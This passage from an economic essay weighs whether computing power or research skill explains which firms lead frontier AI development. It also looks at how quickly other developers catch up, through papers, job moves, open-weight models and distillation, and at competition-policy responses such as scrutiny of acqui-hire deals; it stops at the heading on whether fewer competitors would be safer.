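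A firm about to spend billions on a training run also needs to know how to run it. Suppose, for illustration, that a run costs $1 billion, and that an experienced team succeeds four times in five and an inexperienced one once in five. A successful model costs the first team $1.25 billion on average and the second $5 billion. If both teams eventually release the same model, Mertens and colleagues would record the same training compute for each, because their data leave out failed runs. Their regression therefore misses some of the advantage of skill.

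Skill is also worth more to a firm with more compute. Suppose a group of researchers can get the same training results with 20% less compute. They would save $2 million for a firm with a $10 million compute budget and $2 billion for a firm with a $10 billion budget, so the larger firm can afford to pay them far more. It can also offer them larger experiments, as Google did when it recruited Hinton. The best researchers therefore tend to end up at the firms with the most compute, even if they learned their skills elsewhere.

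Computing power also builds skill, because researchers learn how large models behave by training them. In AI, a firm therefore needs chips to develop absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside research. A firm that stopped training large models would lose practice as well as its place in the rankings, and might struggle to use the next published method even if it later bought the chips.

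Skill also attracts compute. Investors and cloud companies gave OpenAI and Anthropic billions of dollars because they expected the two firms to build good models, and customers now pay for much of the computing. Suppose a firm raises $5 billion because its researchers built an impressive small model, then uses the money to train a much better one. Mertens and colleagues would credit compute with most of the improvement. That would describe the model correctly, but the firm could buy the compute only because of its researchers.

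### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI are the best cases for testing whether a large computing budget is enough. Both were among the five American developers with the most compute, but in late 2026 both trailed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's ranking and set a record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

xAI is the weaker test because it had the least compute of the five, about a third as much as OpenAI. Elon Musk founded it only in 2023, so it is also evidence that money, chips and experienced recruits can bring a new firm close to the frontier quickly. What its parent company did next is more revealing. SpaceX, which bought xAI, expanded its data centres rapidly in 2026 but rented part of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until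 May 2029 for capacity at one data centre in Memphis. By the third quarter SpaceX was among the ten largest providers of cloud infrastructure, according to Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*.

If xAI had lacked only chips, SpaceX would have had a strong reason to keep its own. Instead it rented them to Anthropic, presumably because it expected to earn more that way than by giving them to its own laboratory. That would make sense if Anthropic had better researchers, but also if it had more customers waiting.

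Meta is the better test because its central compute estimate is only 16% below Anthropic's, and the ranges overlap heavily. If Meta was at the bottom of its range and Anthropic at the top, Anthropic had 2.8 times as much compute. By the regression's main estimate, that difference in training compute would lift a score from 50% to about 59%. The more likely difference of 1.2 times would lift it to between 51% and 52%. The compute available for a single model could differ by more than this, and the figures are for December 2025, nearly a year before Claude Fable 5.2's record. Still, it is hard to explain Meta's position mainly by a shortage of chips.

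Prior research doesn't explain Meta's position either. Meta had employed experienced neural-network researchers since it hired LeCun in 2013, eight years before Anthropic existed. It would have ranked near the front by number of past papers or number of chips. Something else must have mattered, perhaps how its managers chose projects or whether it had the people who knew how to train the latest kind of model. Google had a similar problem before ChatGPT.

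The order of the leading firms doesn't match their compute either. taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI told investors it has far more compute than Anthropic, yet Anthropic's model ranked ahead of OpenAI's. But the two firms may have had similar amounts of compute for research. OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025. If Anthropic used two-thirds, roughly its share in early 2026, it would have had about 800,000 H100 equivalents for research, compared with about 870,000 for OpenAI. If so, modest differences in skill could decide which of them leads.

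Compute seems to explain why the leading group is small better than it explains who leads it. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, models near the top of the range used more than 1,000 times as much training compute as those near the bottom, and no plausible advantage in skill would make up for that. But the leading American laboratories' compute differed by a factor of two or three, which differences in skill could easily outweigh. The best open-weight models also lag the closed ones by only months, so exceptional know-how doesn't seem to stay exclusive for long.

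### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

The best evidence would come from an unexpected change in either research skill or computing power while the other stayed the same. Suppose a flood delayed a developer's new data centre by a year but its researchers stayed. If the developer quickly fell behind similar firms, that would be good evidence for compute. If a large team left for a rival with as many chips, and the rival then overtook the team's old employer, that would be evidence for skill. Anyone studying such cases would need to know how much compute each firm used for research, not just its total, since a firm short of chips might keep its research going by serving fewer customers.

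It would also help to have a database that included abandoned training runs and companies that bought chips but never released a competitive model, because it would show how often money fails to produce one. The start-ups founded by researchers who invented the transformer already provide some evidence about what happens when companies have expertise but less money. Nobody seems to have an equally good list of companies that had the chips and tried without the expertise.

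If skill and compute are complements, extra compute should improve some developers' models more than others'. Mertens and colleagues assumed that ten times as much compute adds the same amount to the log-odds for every developer. They tested whether this amount changed over time and found no significant change, but they had too few models to test whether it differed between companies. If extra compute helps experienced developers much more, giving a newcomer the same chips would achieve less than their main estimate implies.

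SpaceX may eventually provide a test. Either side can end the Memphis contract with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX took the capacity back for xAI, and xAI caught up with Anthropic without hiring many people from the leading developers, that would suggest xAI had lacked compute. If xAI still trailed two years later, it would be much harder to blame a shortage of chips.

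## How fast does frontier knowledge reach other developers?

Other developers usually match a leading public model within a few months, but the leading laboratories may be further ahead with models they haven't released. Followers learn from papers, people who change jobs, downloadable models, and distillation, but they already need to know a good deal to use any of these.

### Papers

A published paper makes an idea available to everyone at once, with some evidence that it works. It usually leaves out the failed attempts, the software and most details of the training data. A reader has to pick out the paper from thousands of others, fill in what it omits and have the chips to try the idea.

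Leading laboratories now reveal less about their best models than they used to. Google's 2017 paper described the transformer in enough detail for others to rebuild it, but OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither the model's size nor its training compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) acknowledges that the public can't see what happens inside AI laboratories. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), even Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October with a launch post instead of a technical report.

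These examples show that developers withhold details of particular products, but not that they publish fewer papers. Counting papers wouldn't show whether useful methods still spread, because a laboratory can publish many papers and withhold the one its rivals need. The shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured suggests that useful methods kept spreading until at least early 2025, although people changing jobs may account for some of that spread.

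Secrecy should hurt a laboratory's close rivals more than distant ones. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, if the knowledge that leaks to other firms shrinks by 60 units, a firm that absorbs half of what leaks loses 30 units, and a firm that absorbs a tenth loses 6. A laboratory that stops publishing therefore mainly protects itself from the few firms that could have used its papers.

### Staff moves

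People who change jobs bring tacit knowledge, including which approaches their old employer tried and abandoned. They can't bring its chips, and they have no right to take its software or data. To use their knowledge, the new employer needs staff who can understand it and enough computing power to apply it.

In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (October 2026), Li, Zheng and colleagues measured how these moves are distributed, using about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. They identified AI jobs by searching job titles and descriptions for 213 terms. For each year from 2010 to 2022, they counted people who left an AI job at one listed company for another listed company in the same region. The regions were the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, which the table combines.

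| | AI jobs, 2010 | AI jobs, 2022 | Other jobs, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arrivals going to the top tenth of hiring firms | 55.8% | 73.0% | about 83% |
| Gini coefficient (0 if all hiring firms get the same number, close to 1 if one gets nearly everyone) | 0.602 | 0.785 | about 0.885 |

AI hiring became much more concentrated, but was still less so than hiring in general. Part of the rise may come from growth in the number of people changing jobs. The study counts only firms that hired at least one person, and when few people move, most of those firms hire one or two, so measured inequality stays low.

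Li and colleagues also estimated how strongly past hiring predicts new hiring. Their results imply that an American firm with ten times as many past AI hires as another attracts about 11 times as many new ones. The multiple is about 17 for AI hires in Southeast Asia and about 9 for other jobs in the United States. This may be because good researchers want to work with each other, but some firms may also have more money to spend every year.

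But the leading firms kept changing. Li and colleagues ranked firms by a measure that gives more weight to workers arriving from other well-placed firms, and called the top tenth the core. On average, 72.6% of firms in the American AI core were still in it a year later, compared with 90.5% in the core for other jobs. In Southeast Asia, the AI figure was only 32%. Some of this turnover is probably noise, because far fewer people move between AI jobs than between other jobs, so a handful of hires can change a firm's rank.

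When a firm moved up this ranking by a typical amount (one standard deviation), it was worth about 2.3% more the following year, even after allowing for the size of its AI workforce. The link with earnings was weaker. These links could mean that new arrivals bring useful knowledge, or that investors and job-seekers are both attracted to firms with good prospects.

The study is good evidence that AI workers increasingly join a small group of large employers, but it offers little evidence of how fast frontier know-how spreads. It leaves out universities and private companies, so it wouldn't include Hinton's move from Toronto to Google, Sutskever's from Google to OpenAI, or the departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI. Its definition of an AI job is also so broad that JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors rank among the ten most central American firms. A dozen people might be enough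 to carry a new training method to a rival, and their moves would barely change a count of all AI workers.

### Downloadable models

An open-weight model gives other developers its capabilities without most of the knowledge used to build it. They can run the model, adapt it and examine its parameters, but the parameters don't reveal what data it was trained on or which experiments failed.

Even running a large model takes many chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and running the model takes additional memory. Smaller models are easier to run but further behind the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

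Improving a downloaded model takes much more than access to its weights. Maier reports that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, mainly by adding far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot also reworked its training software so that extra compute gave reliable gains. Anyone else could have started from K3, but they would have needed similar tasks, software and compute, and staff who knew how to use them.

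### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model on 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, he identified the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

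The result depends on the day chosen. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind Fable 5.1 when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so it had caught up with Fable 5.1 within 52 days of that model's release.

The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its own general index, compared with three months in October 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, which combines 17 sets of tests, found a much longer lag on private tests. Developers can tune their models to public tests, even unintentionally, so private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a small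 trial whose results are consistent with this. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, but the open-weight models struggled even with those.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index that Epoch AI built from cybersecurity tests. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 160 points. It ranked between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March, with 157 points, and GPT-5.5 from April, with 162. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

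Other estimates are similar. The UK's AI Security Institute, which runs its own cybersecurity tests, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag had fallen since 2025, when it was six to ten months. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged GLM-5.3's ability to build complete cyberattacks on its own to be similar to that of a model Anthropic had announced five months before.

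| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |

Measured gaps in cybersecurity ability between frontier developers and others may become harder to interpret. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attack code before releasing its weights, so the model's score on tests of that ability will understate what Moonshot knows how to build.

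Extrapolating from past lags is also risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin used them to forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

### Unreleased models

These measurements start when a closed model becomes available, but its developer may have had it for months by then. The relationship is simple:

public lag = true lag + follower's delay before release − leader's delay before release

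The gap between public releases understates how far behind a follower is whenever the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does. Suppose a leading laboratory finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 May, and a follower finishes an equally good model on 1 August and releases it that day. The releases are three months apart, but the follower finished its model seven months after the leader.

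The delay before a model's public release varies a lot. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners only 13 days before its public release in October 2026. Anthropic had a first version of Claude by summer 2022 but did not release one until March 2023. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the scores earlier with private models, but outsiders rarely learn when. Leaders probably hold models back longer than followers on average, since a follower that has just caught up will want customers to know before the next closed model comes out.

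The lag between public releases also doesn't account for what a leading laboratory is training now. When a follower matches the leader's model from last spring, the leader may be testing one that is two generations newer.

### How much does distillation explain?

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. The new model can pick up ways of solving problems that the stronger model's developer found after a lot of experimentation. But the answers don't show how the stronger model was trained, and a developer that only copied them would find it hard to get ahead of the model's developer. Distillation also requires a base model good enough to learn from the answers, and staff who know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer.

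In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In November, Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

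Suspicion that Chinese developers relied on distillation grew when they went about two months without a notable release after Anthropic strengthened its defences against it. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese columnist 佘 (2026) replies that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 despite those defences. 佘 also cites Moonshot's statement that K3's gains came mainly from original changes to the model's design, such as a new attention mechanism.

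None of this is conclusive. A developer can train an original design on answers from another developer's model, and it can collect those answers before the defences are in place. Two months without a release is weak evidence, because developers release models at irregular intervals. Raschka's figures count slightly against distillation as the main explanation. If it were, effective defences should have lengthened the lag, but K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. This compares only two releases, though, and outsiders can't tell how well the defences worked.

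Distillation probably shortens the lag but doesn't fully explain it. If it did, any company with a few thousand chips and a subscription could get within three months of the frontier, and very few have. Distillation could still explain part of the difference between Chinese and American open-weight models. Amazon presumably has more to fear from breaking a supplier's terms than Moonshot does, and Ergo was about three months further behind than K3.1 Pro. But Moonshot may also be better at training models. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled answers, but only the developers could do that.

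### Can AI absorb research for a firm?

Cohen and Levinthal assumed that people do a firm's learning. If AI models can read papers, write code and run experiments, a firm might be able to use outside research with much less prior research of its own. AI models could also help the leading firms widen their lead, since those firms can use their best models before anyone else.

Pedota revised the theory of absorptive capacity in *Minds and machines* (2026) to account for AI. The study draws on 40 interviews at eight small and medium-sized Italian firms that use and sell AI. Pedota argues that people learn by relating new ideas to what they already know, which keeps a firm close to its existing fields. AI finds statistical patterns instead, so a firm with plenty of varied data can learn about fields its staff don't know well. A model trained on an experienced employee's decisions can also preserve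 some of that person's tacit knowledge and make it available to colleagues.

This would weaken lockout, because a firm that skipped the early years of a field could partly catch up using data and AI. But Pedota also describes a new way for leaders to stay ahead. More data improves a firm's AI, which then helps the firm decide what data to collect next. The firm also still needs AI specialists who work closely with subject experts. These hypotheses are plausible, but the study didn't measure whether any firm learned more. Its interviewees also sell AI, and their firms have fewer than 250 employees, so the study is not much of a guide to frontier developers.

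The earlier two-firm example shows how either outcome could happen. Firm A had 60 units of knowledge and firm B had 12, mostly because A absorbed half of the 100 units of public science and B only a tenth. If AI that anyone could buy let both firms absorb 60% of the public science, A would have 70 units and B 62, and the gap would fall from 48 to 8. If instead only A had the AI, and it doubled A's own research from 10 units to 20, the gap would grow to 58 even if A absorbed no more public science than before.

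So far, AI seems to help people with less expertise without making expertise unnecessary. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude programming sessions. People from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, but those who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction. In Epoch AI's trial, even the best models fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results, the tasks where an inexperienced follower would need the most help.

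Among the leading developers, Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's role in its own research. In September 2026, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. The estimate is rough because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next at difficult points in real research, and Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

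Claude can do 26% of the work without research going much faster. If it took over that share completely and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could do about 35% more (1/0.74 = 1.35). The actual gain could be smaller because staff have to supervise Claude, or larger because it speeds up some of their other work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Experiments also need chips, so AI researchers that propose more experiments will run out of available chips sooner.

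Developers behind the frontier can get most of the same AI help as the leaders, because any firm that Anthropic or OpenAI accepts as a customer can use their public models to read papers and write code, within their terms. But the leaders can use each new model before they release it, and this head start matters more if each model speeds up work on the next. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could also pull ahead by training models directly on user feedback, which other developers can't get from a paper or a download.

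Telling which effect is stronger requires knowing when a leading laboratory's internal models first reached a given level and how long followers with similar compute took to match it. If that lag shrank from one generation of models to the next while AI did more of the research, AI would be helping followers more, and if the lag grew, AI would be helping leaders more. The public lag could stay at three months in both cases, because a leader that got further ahead might hold its models back for longer. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems, and they could record when its models reach each level.

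Comparing followers with each other would test the theory of absorptive capacity more directly. At present, a developer with many experienced researchers should match a new model sooner than an equally well-equipped one with few. If that difference disappeared as both came to rely on AI, then AI would be replacing the prior knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm had to build for itself.

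## What should competition policy do about a frontier of few firms?

Competition authorities don't have a strong case for breaking up the leading AI developers today, but they have good reason to examine deals in which a large firm takes over a start-up's research team. Capability and sales can be concentrated to different degrees. For example, three firms could build the best models while customers spread most of their spending across dozens of others, whose cheaper models were good enough for most work.

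### Few leaders, many sellers

The number of companies selling language models has grown quickly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted them in a June 2026 policy brief. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models.

| What they counted | Earlier | Later | Source |
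|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of language models | 9 (January 2024) | 47 (April 2026) | OECD |
| Developers with the best model at some price | 2 (three years earlier) | 8 (2026) | OECD |
| Developers with models on the market | 43 (January 2025) | 85 (December 2025) | Demirer and colleagues |
| Companies that run models for customers | 27 (early 2025) | 90 (late 2025) | Demirer and colleagues |

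Most of the newcomers in the OpenRouter data released open-weight models, and the number of firms with closed models stayed fairly stable. A cheap, mediocre model can also be the best at its price, so the rise from two developers to eight doesn't mean eight firms can build a frontier system.

Prices have fallen and the leaders keep changing. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Matching the best models of 2023 became about a thousand times cheaper, according to Demirer and colleagues. On OpenRouter, the most-used model typically kept its place for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of use there at some point in 2025.

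Prices can fall without strong competition, because better chips and methods reduce costs, and even a monopolist would pass on some of the saving. Customers' bills may also rise, since AI agents use far more text per task than chatbots do. A better test of competition is whether the leaders can charge more than their rivals, and they can. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar test scores, yet handled less than 30% of the text. In 2026 Tech Policy Press reported estimates from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open models do about a third of the world's AI work for about 4% of the money. That would mean customers pay about 12 times as much for the same amount of work from closed models.

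This premium could reflect market power or quality that the tests miss. OpenRouter data probably overstates how readily customers switch between models, because people use the service partly to make switching easy. On Microsoft's cloud, most firms that used several models still used one for more than 90% of their work.

An authority also has to decide which products compete with each other. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, warns against inferring market power directly from concentration and notes that the conclusion can depend on how the market is defined. For example, there may be dozens of adequate suppliers for translation but only three for the hardest programming work.

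### Will the number of leaders shrink?

Korinek and Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that the market tends towards a few firms. A developer pays the large fixed cost of training a model before it has any customers, and the same model can then serve many customers and uses. A firm with more sales can therefore spread that cost more widely. In the extreme case, a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could.

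Some simple arithmetic shows how many firms could survive:

maximum number of firms = customers' total payments minus the cost of running the models ÷ one firm's cost of staying at the frontier

Suppose customers pay developers $120 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each firm spends $30 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support four firms. If a price war halves the $120 billion, the market can support only two. If both figures double, it can still support four, so growth in the market doesn't necessarily bring in more developers. The actual number may stay higher for a while, because investors can cover losses for years and Google can pay for AI with profits from search.

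The market can therefore have fierce price competition now and still end up with fewer firms later. According to a summary on progress.org, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, the economists' own evidence includes firms undercutting one another and a new company reaching the top in 17 months. That counts against the idea that the market is already closed to new firms, but entry has become much more expensive since.

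Korinek and Vipra also worry that the market could tip, meaning that an early lead reinforces itself until one firm dominates. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models one way this could happen. Users generate data that improves an AI model, and the better model attracts more users. The market moves towards monopoly if new data improves the model enough relative to how fast old data loses its value. The paper predicts more concentration as developers rely less on fixed public datasets and more on user feedback. If this effect were already strong, though, ChatGPT's huge early lead in users should have kept OpenAI in front, but in late 2026 Anthropic had the top-ranked model.

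Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj reach a similar forecast in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024). They ask whether firms can control the knowledge their innovations generate (appropriability) and whether entrants need complementary assets that established firms can withhold. Developers seem to have trouble keeping their methods exclusive, since others match their public models within months. But few firms own the chips and data centres, so Azoulay and colleagues expect an oligopoly, a market with a handful of sellers.

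They suggest that a "rogue" technology giant might prevent this by giving models away to weaken its rivals. Open-weight models have put pressure on prices, but the best ones in late 2026 came from Chinese developers such as Moonshot. Küsters and Kullas (2026) report in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* that the use of open models has increased dramatically, but they still consider computing power the most important bottleneck.

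The market data fit an oligopoly with real competition better than a monopoly. They are weaker evidence of how long this will last, because all the figures come from a period when investors were willing to fund losses.

### Cloud partnerships

Large firms can gain absorptive capacity by investing in a laboratory that already has it. A January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received shares in the developers' revenue or equity, and in some cases consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. Some cloud companies also received intellectual property and confidential technical information from the developers.

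FTC staff worried that these terms could limit other developers' access to computing and engineers, make it expensive for a laboratory to change cloud provider, and give the partners knowledge that others lacked. The staff did not conclude that any partnership was illegal.

Knowledge of this kind probably helps a cloud company design chips and data centres. Amazon, for example, can learn what frontier training requires because Anthropic trains on its chips. It helps less with building a frontier model. Microsoft had been OpenAI's partner for more than seven years by late 2026 and was still not a frontier developer, as one would expect if the most important know-how stays with the people who train the models.

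Between 2024 and 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked at Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, and at Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic, and decided that none met the legal tests for a merger review. It found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it.

The partnerships also created competition. Without them, OpenAI and Anthropic would have struggled to pay for computing, and Google might have faced no independent rival at the frontier. Some ties have also loosened. Demirer and colleagues note that Microsoft began selling Anthropic's models on its cloud. Exclusivity and access to confidential information probably deserve more scrutiny than the investments themselves.

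### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

A large firm can also hire a start-up's researchers and pay to license its technology without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft paid $650 million to license technology from the chatbot company Inflection and hired most of its staff, as Consilium Law recounts. Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character had the same form. People in the industry call these deals acqui-hires, or reverse acqui-hires when the start-up survives as a company.

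The buyer gets tacit knowledge and people who already know how to work together, which should avoid some of the delay Cohen and Levinthal expected when a firm hires newcomers one at a time. The start-up can use the licence fee to pay its investors.

American merger rules may miss these deals. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires firms to notify the FTC and the Justice Department of mergers above a certain size, $133.9 million in 2026 according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). But the duty applies only if the buyer acquires shares or assets, as American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* explains. A start-up that grants a non-exclusive licence still owns its technology, and a firm that hires people doesn't acquire them as assets, so the parties tend to conclude that they have nothing to report.

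WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) points out that the authorities can still challenge a deal nobody reported, and that the law forbids firms to structure a deal to avoid reporting it. But FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that completed deals are hard to unwind. Although a court can order a firm to sell a factory, it can't take back what researchers have already taught their new colleagues.

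Nvidia's deal with Groq, a designer of chips for running AI models, is the main test so far. In December 2025 Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts the price at $17 billion. Groq had been valued at $7 billion, according to 许's *规避反垄断审查？* in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. Nvidia paid more than twice that valuation even though Groq remains free to license the technology to others, which suggests that Nvidia wanted more than the licence.

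The Justice Department opened an inquiry soon afterwards and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. In *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the department could seek fines but will probably not try to undo the deal. It would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger, although Groq still exists and the licence didn't transfer control. The inquiry has not deterred Nvidia from pursuing a similar deal with Poolside, an AI developer. In August 2026 Wallstreetcn reported that Nvidia planned to pay $6 billion to license Poolside's models, invest another $1 billion and take on more than 100 of its staff.

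The FTC began examining these deals in January 2026. In March its top antitrust official said they appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). That month the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public whether reporting rules should change. In June Ferguson said the FTC was finding the deals earlier and still studying whether its powers were sufficient. The agencies do not appear to have proposed a new rule since.

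British law already takes a broader approach. The UK authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, amounted to a merger. It then cleared the deal because it saw no serious threat to competition.

It is hard to tell whether a buyer wants to use a team or keep it from rivals. FTC commissioner Mark Meador has warned about the second motive. His concern is consistent with Gilbert and Newbery's argument that an incumbent will outbid others to protect its position. Ferguson told MLex that the market for language models is so competitive that firms are more likely to want the technology for their own products. An authority could look at earlier deals and check, for example, whether the buyer gave the team enough chips and released anything based on its work.

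### Which remedies would help?

A reporting duty for large team purchases seems the most useful change. It could apply when a firm pays a start-up more than the existing threshold and hires, say, half its technical staff within a year. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) warns that a loosely written rule would cover many ordinary hires and licences. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects in its *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) that many of the changes under consideration would cost more than they were worth. A rule requiring both a large payment and the hiring of a large share of the staff would catch few ordinary deals.

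Blocking a deal is a bigger step than requiring a report. Researchers can still resign if a deal is blocked, and a start-up that can't afford enough chips may fail if it stays independent. Investors also fund start-ups partly because a larger firm might buy them. Authorities should therefore ask what the team would probably have done without the deal. Ordinary acquisitions matter too. In October 2026, the Justice Department was looking into Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

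Azoulay and colleagues suggest shared access to complementary assets, which in AI would mainly mean computing power. Authorities could stop a cloud company from refusing to serve a rival laboratory or charging it more than others. This would help a firm that lacked chips only if it already had an experienced team. It also wouldn't create more chips, so while supply is short, giving capacity to one developer would leave less for others. Owners will sometimes rent to competitors without an order, as SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google show.

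Compulsory licensing has the best historical evidence. In 1956, Bell, the US telephone monopoly, settled government accusations that it had shut competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The settlement, a consent decree, let Bell keep its monopoly but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with inventions that built on closely matched patents from other owners. In a 2017 version, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that the decree increased follow-on innovation by 17%, mainly among young and small companies.

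The increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications. Bell still ran the telephone network and made its own equipment, so a newcomer with free use of Bell's patents presumably had few customers. Licensing seems to have helped firms that could sell without going through Bell, but it did little to open Bell's own market.

The decree is not a good model for frontier AI. Patents describe an invention publicly, but a frontier developer's most valuable methods are secret or tacit, so an authority would have to order firms to hand over model weights, data or training software. Weights would give rivals a model's capabilities but not the knowledge needed to build it, and anyone could misuse them if they leaked. Weights would also become outdated quickly, because open-weight developers usually match a leading public model within a year, while the Bell lawsuit took seven years.

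Separation would stop a firm from owning both a frontier laboratory and the cloud or search business that gives the laboratory an advantage. That would directly address the risk that a cloud owner favours its own models. But Google's chips, data centres and researchers helped it recover after ChatGPT, and breaking up the company might have left one fewer competitor at the frontier. Forcing cloud companies to sell their stakes in independent laboratories could also backfire. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the demand in March 2025. Separation makes more sense if a cloud owner starts to withhold computing from rivals and milder orders fail to stop it.

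### Fewer laboratories, fewer bets

Large laboratories can sustain research that smaller firms can't. Market power helped pay for research at Bell Labs and at many of the firms that Arora and colleagues call Leaders, and a frontier training run now costs more than most companies could risk. But a large firm can neglect its own discoveries, as Google did when it invested too little in the transformer. OpenAI's independence mattered because its managers could make a different investment decision.

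Suppose three laboratories each have a 20% chance of pursuing an approach that turns out to be important, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one pursues it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If the same researchers and chips were divided among six laboratories, and each was so much weaker that its chance fell to 10%, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, so the split would not raise the chance. If each still had a 15% chance, the combined chance would be 62%.

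More laboratories help if they remain large enough to try expensive ideas and don't all try the same ones. Both conditions are in doubt, because large experiments keep getting more expensive and researchers who move between laboratories take their ideas with them. The possible benefit of having more laboratories is therefore a stronger reason to protect an existing capable one than to split one in two.

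### Would fewer competitors be safer?

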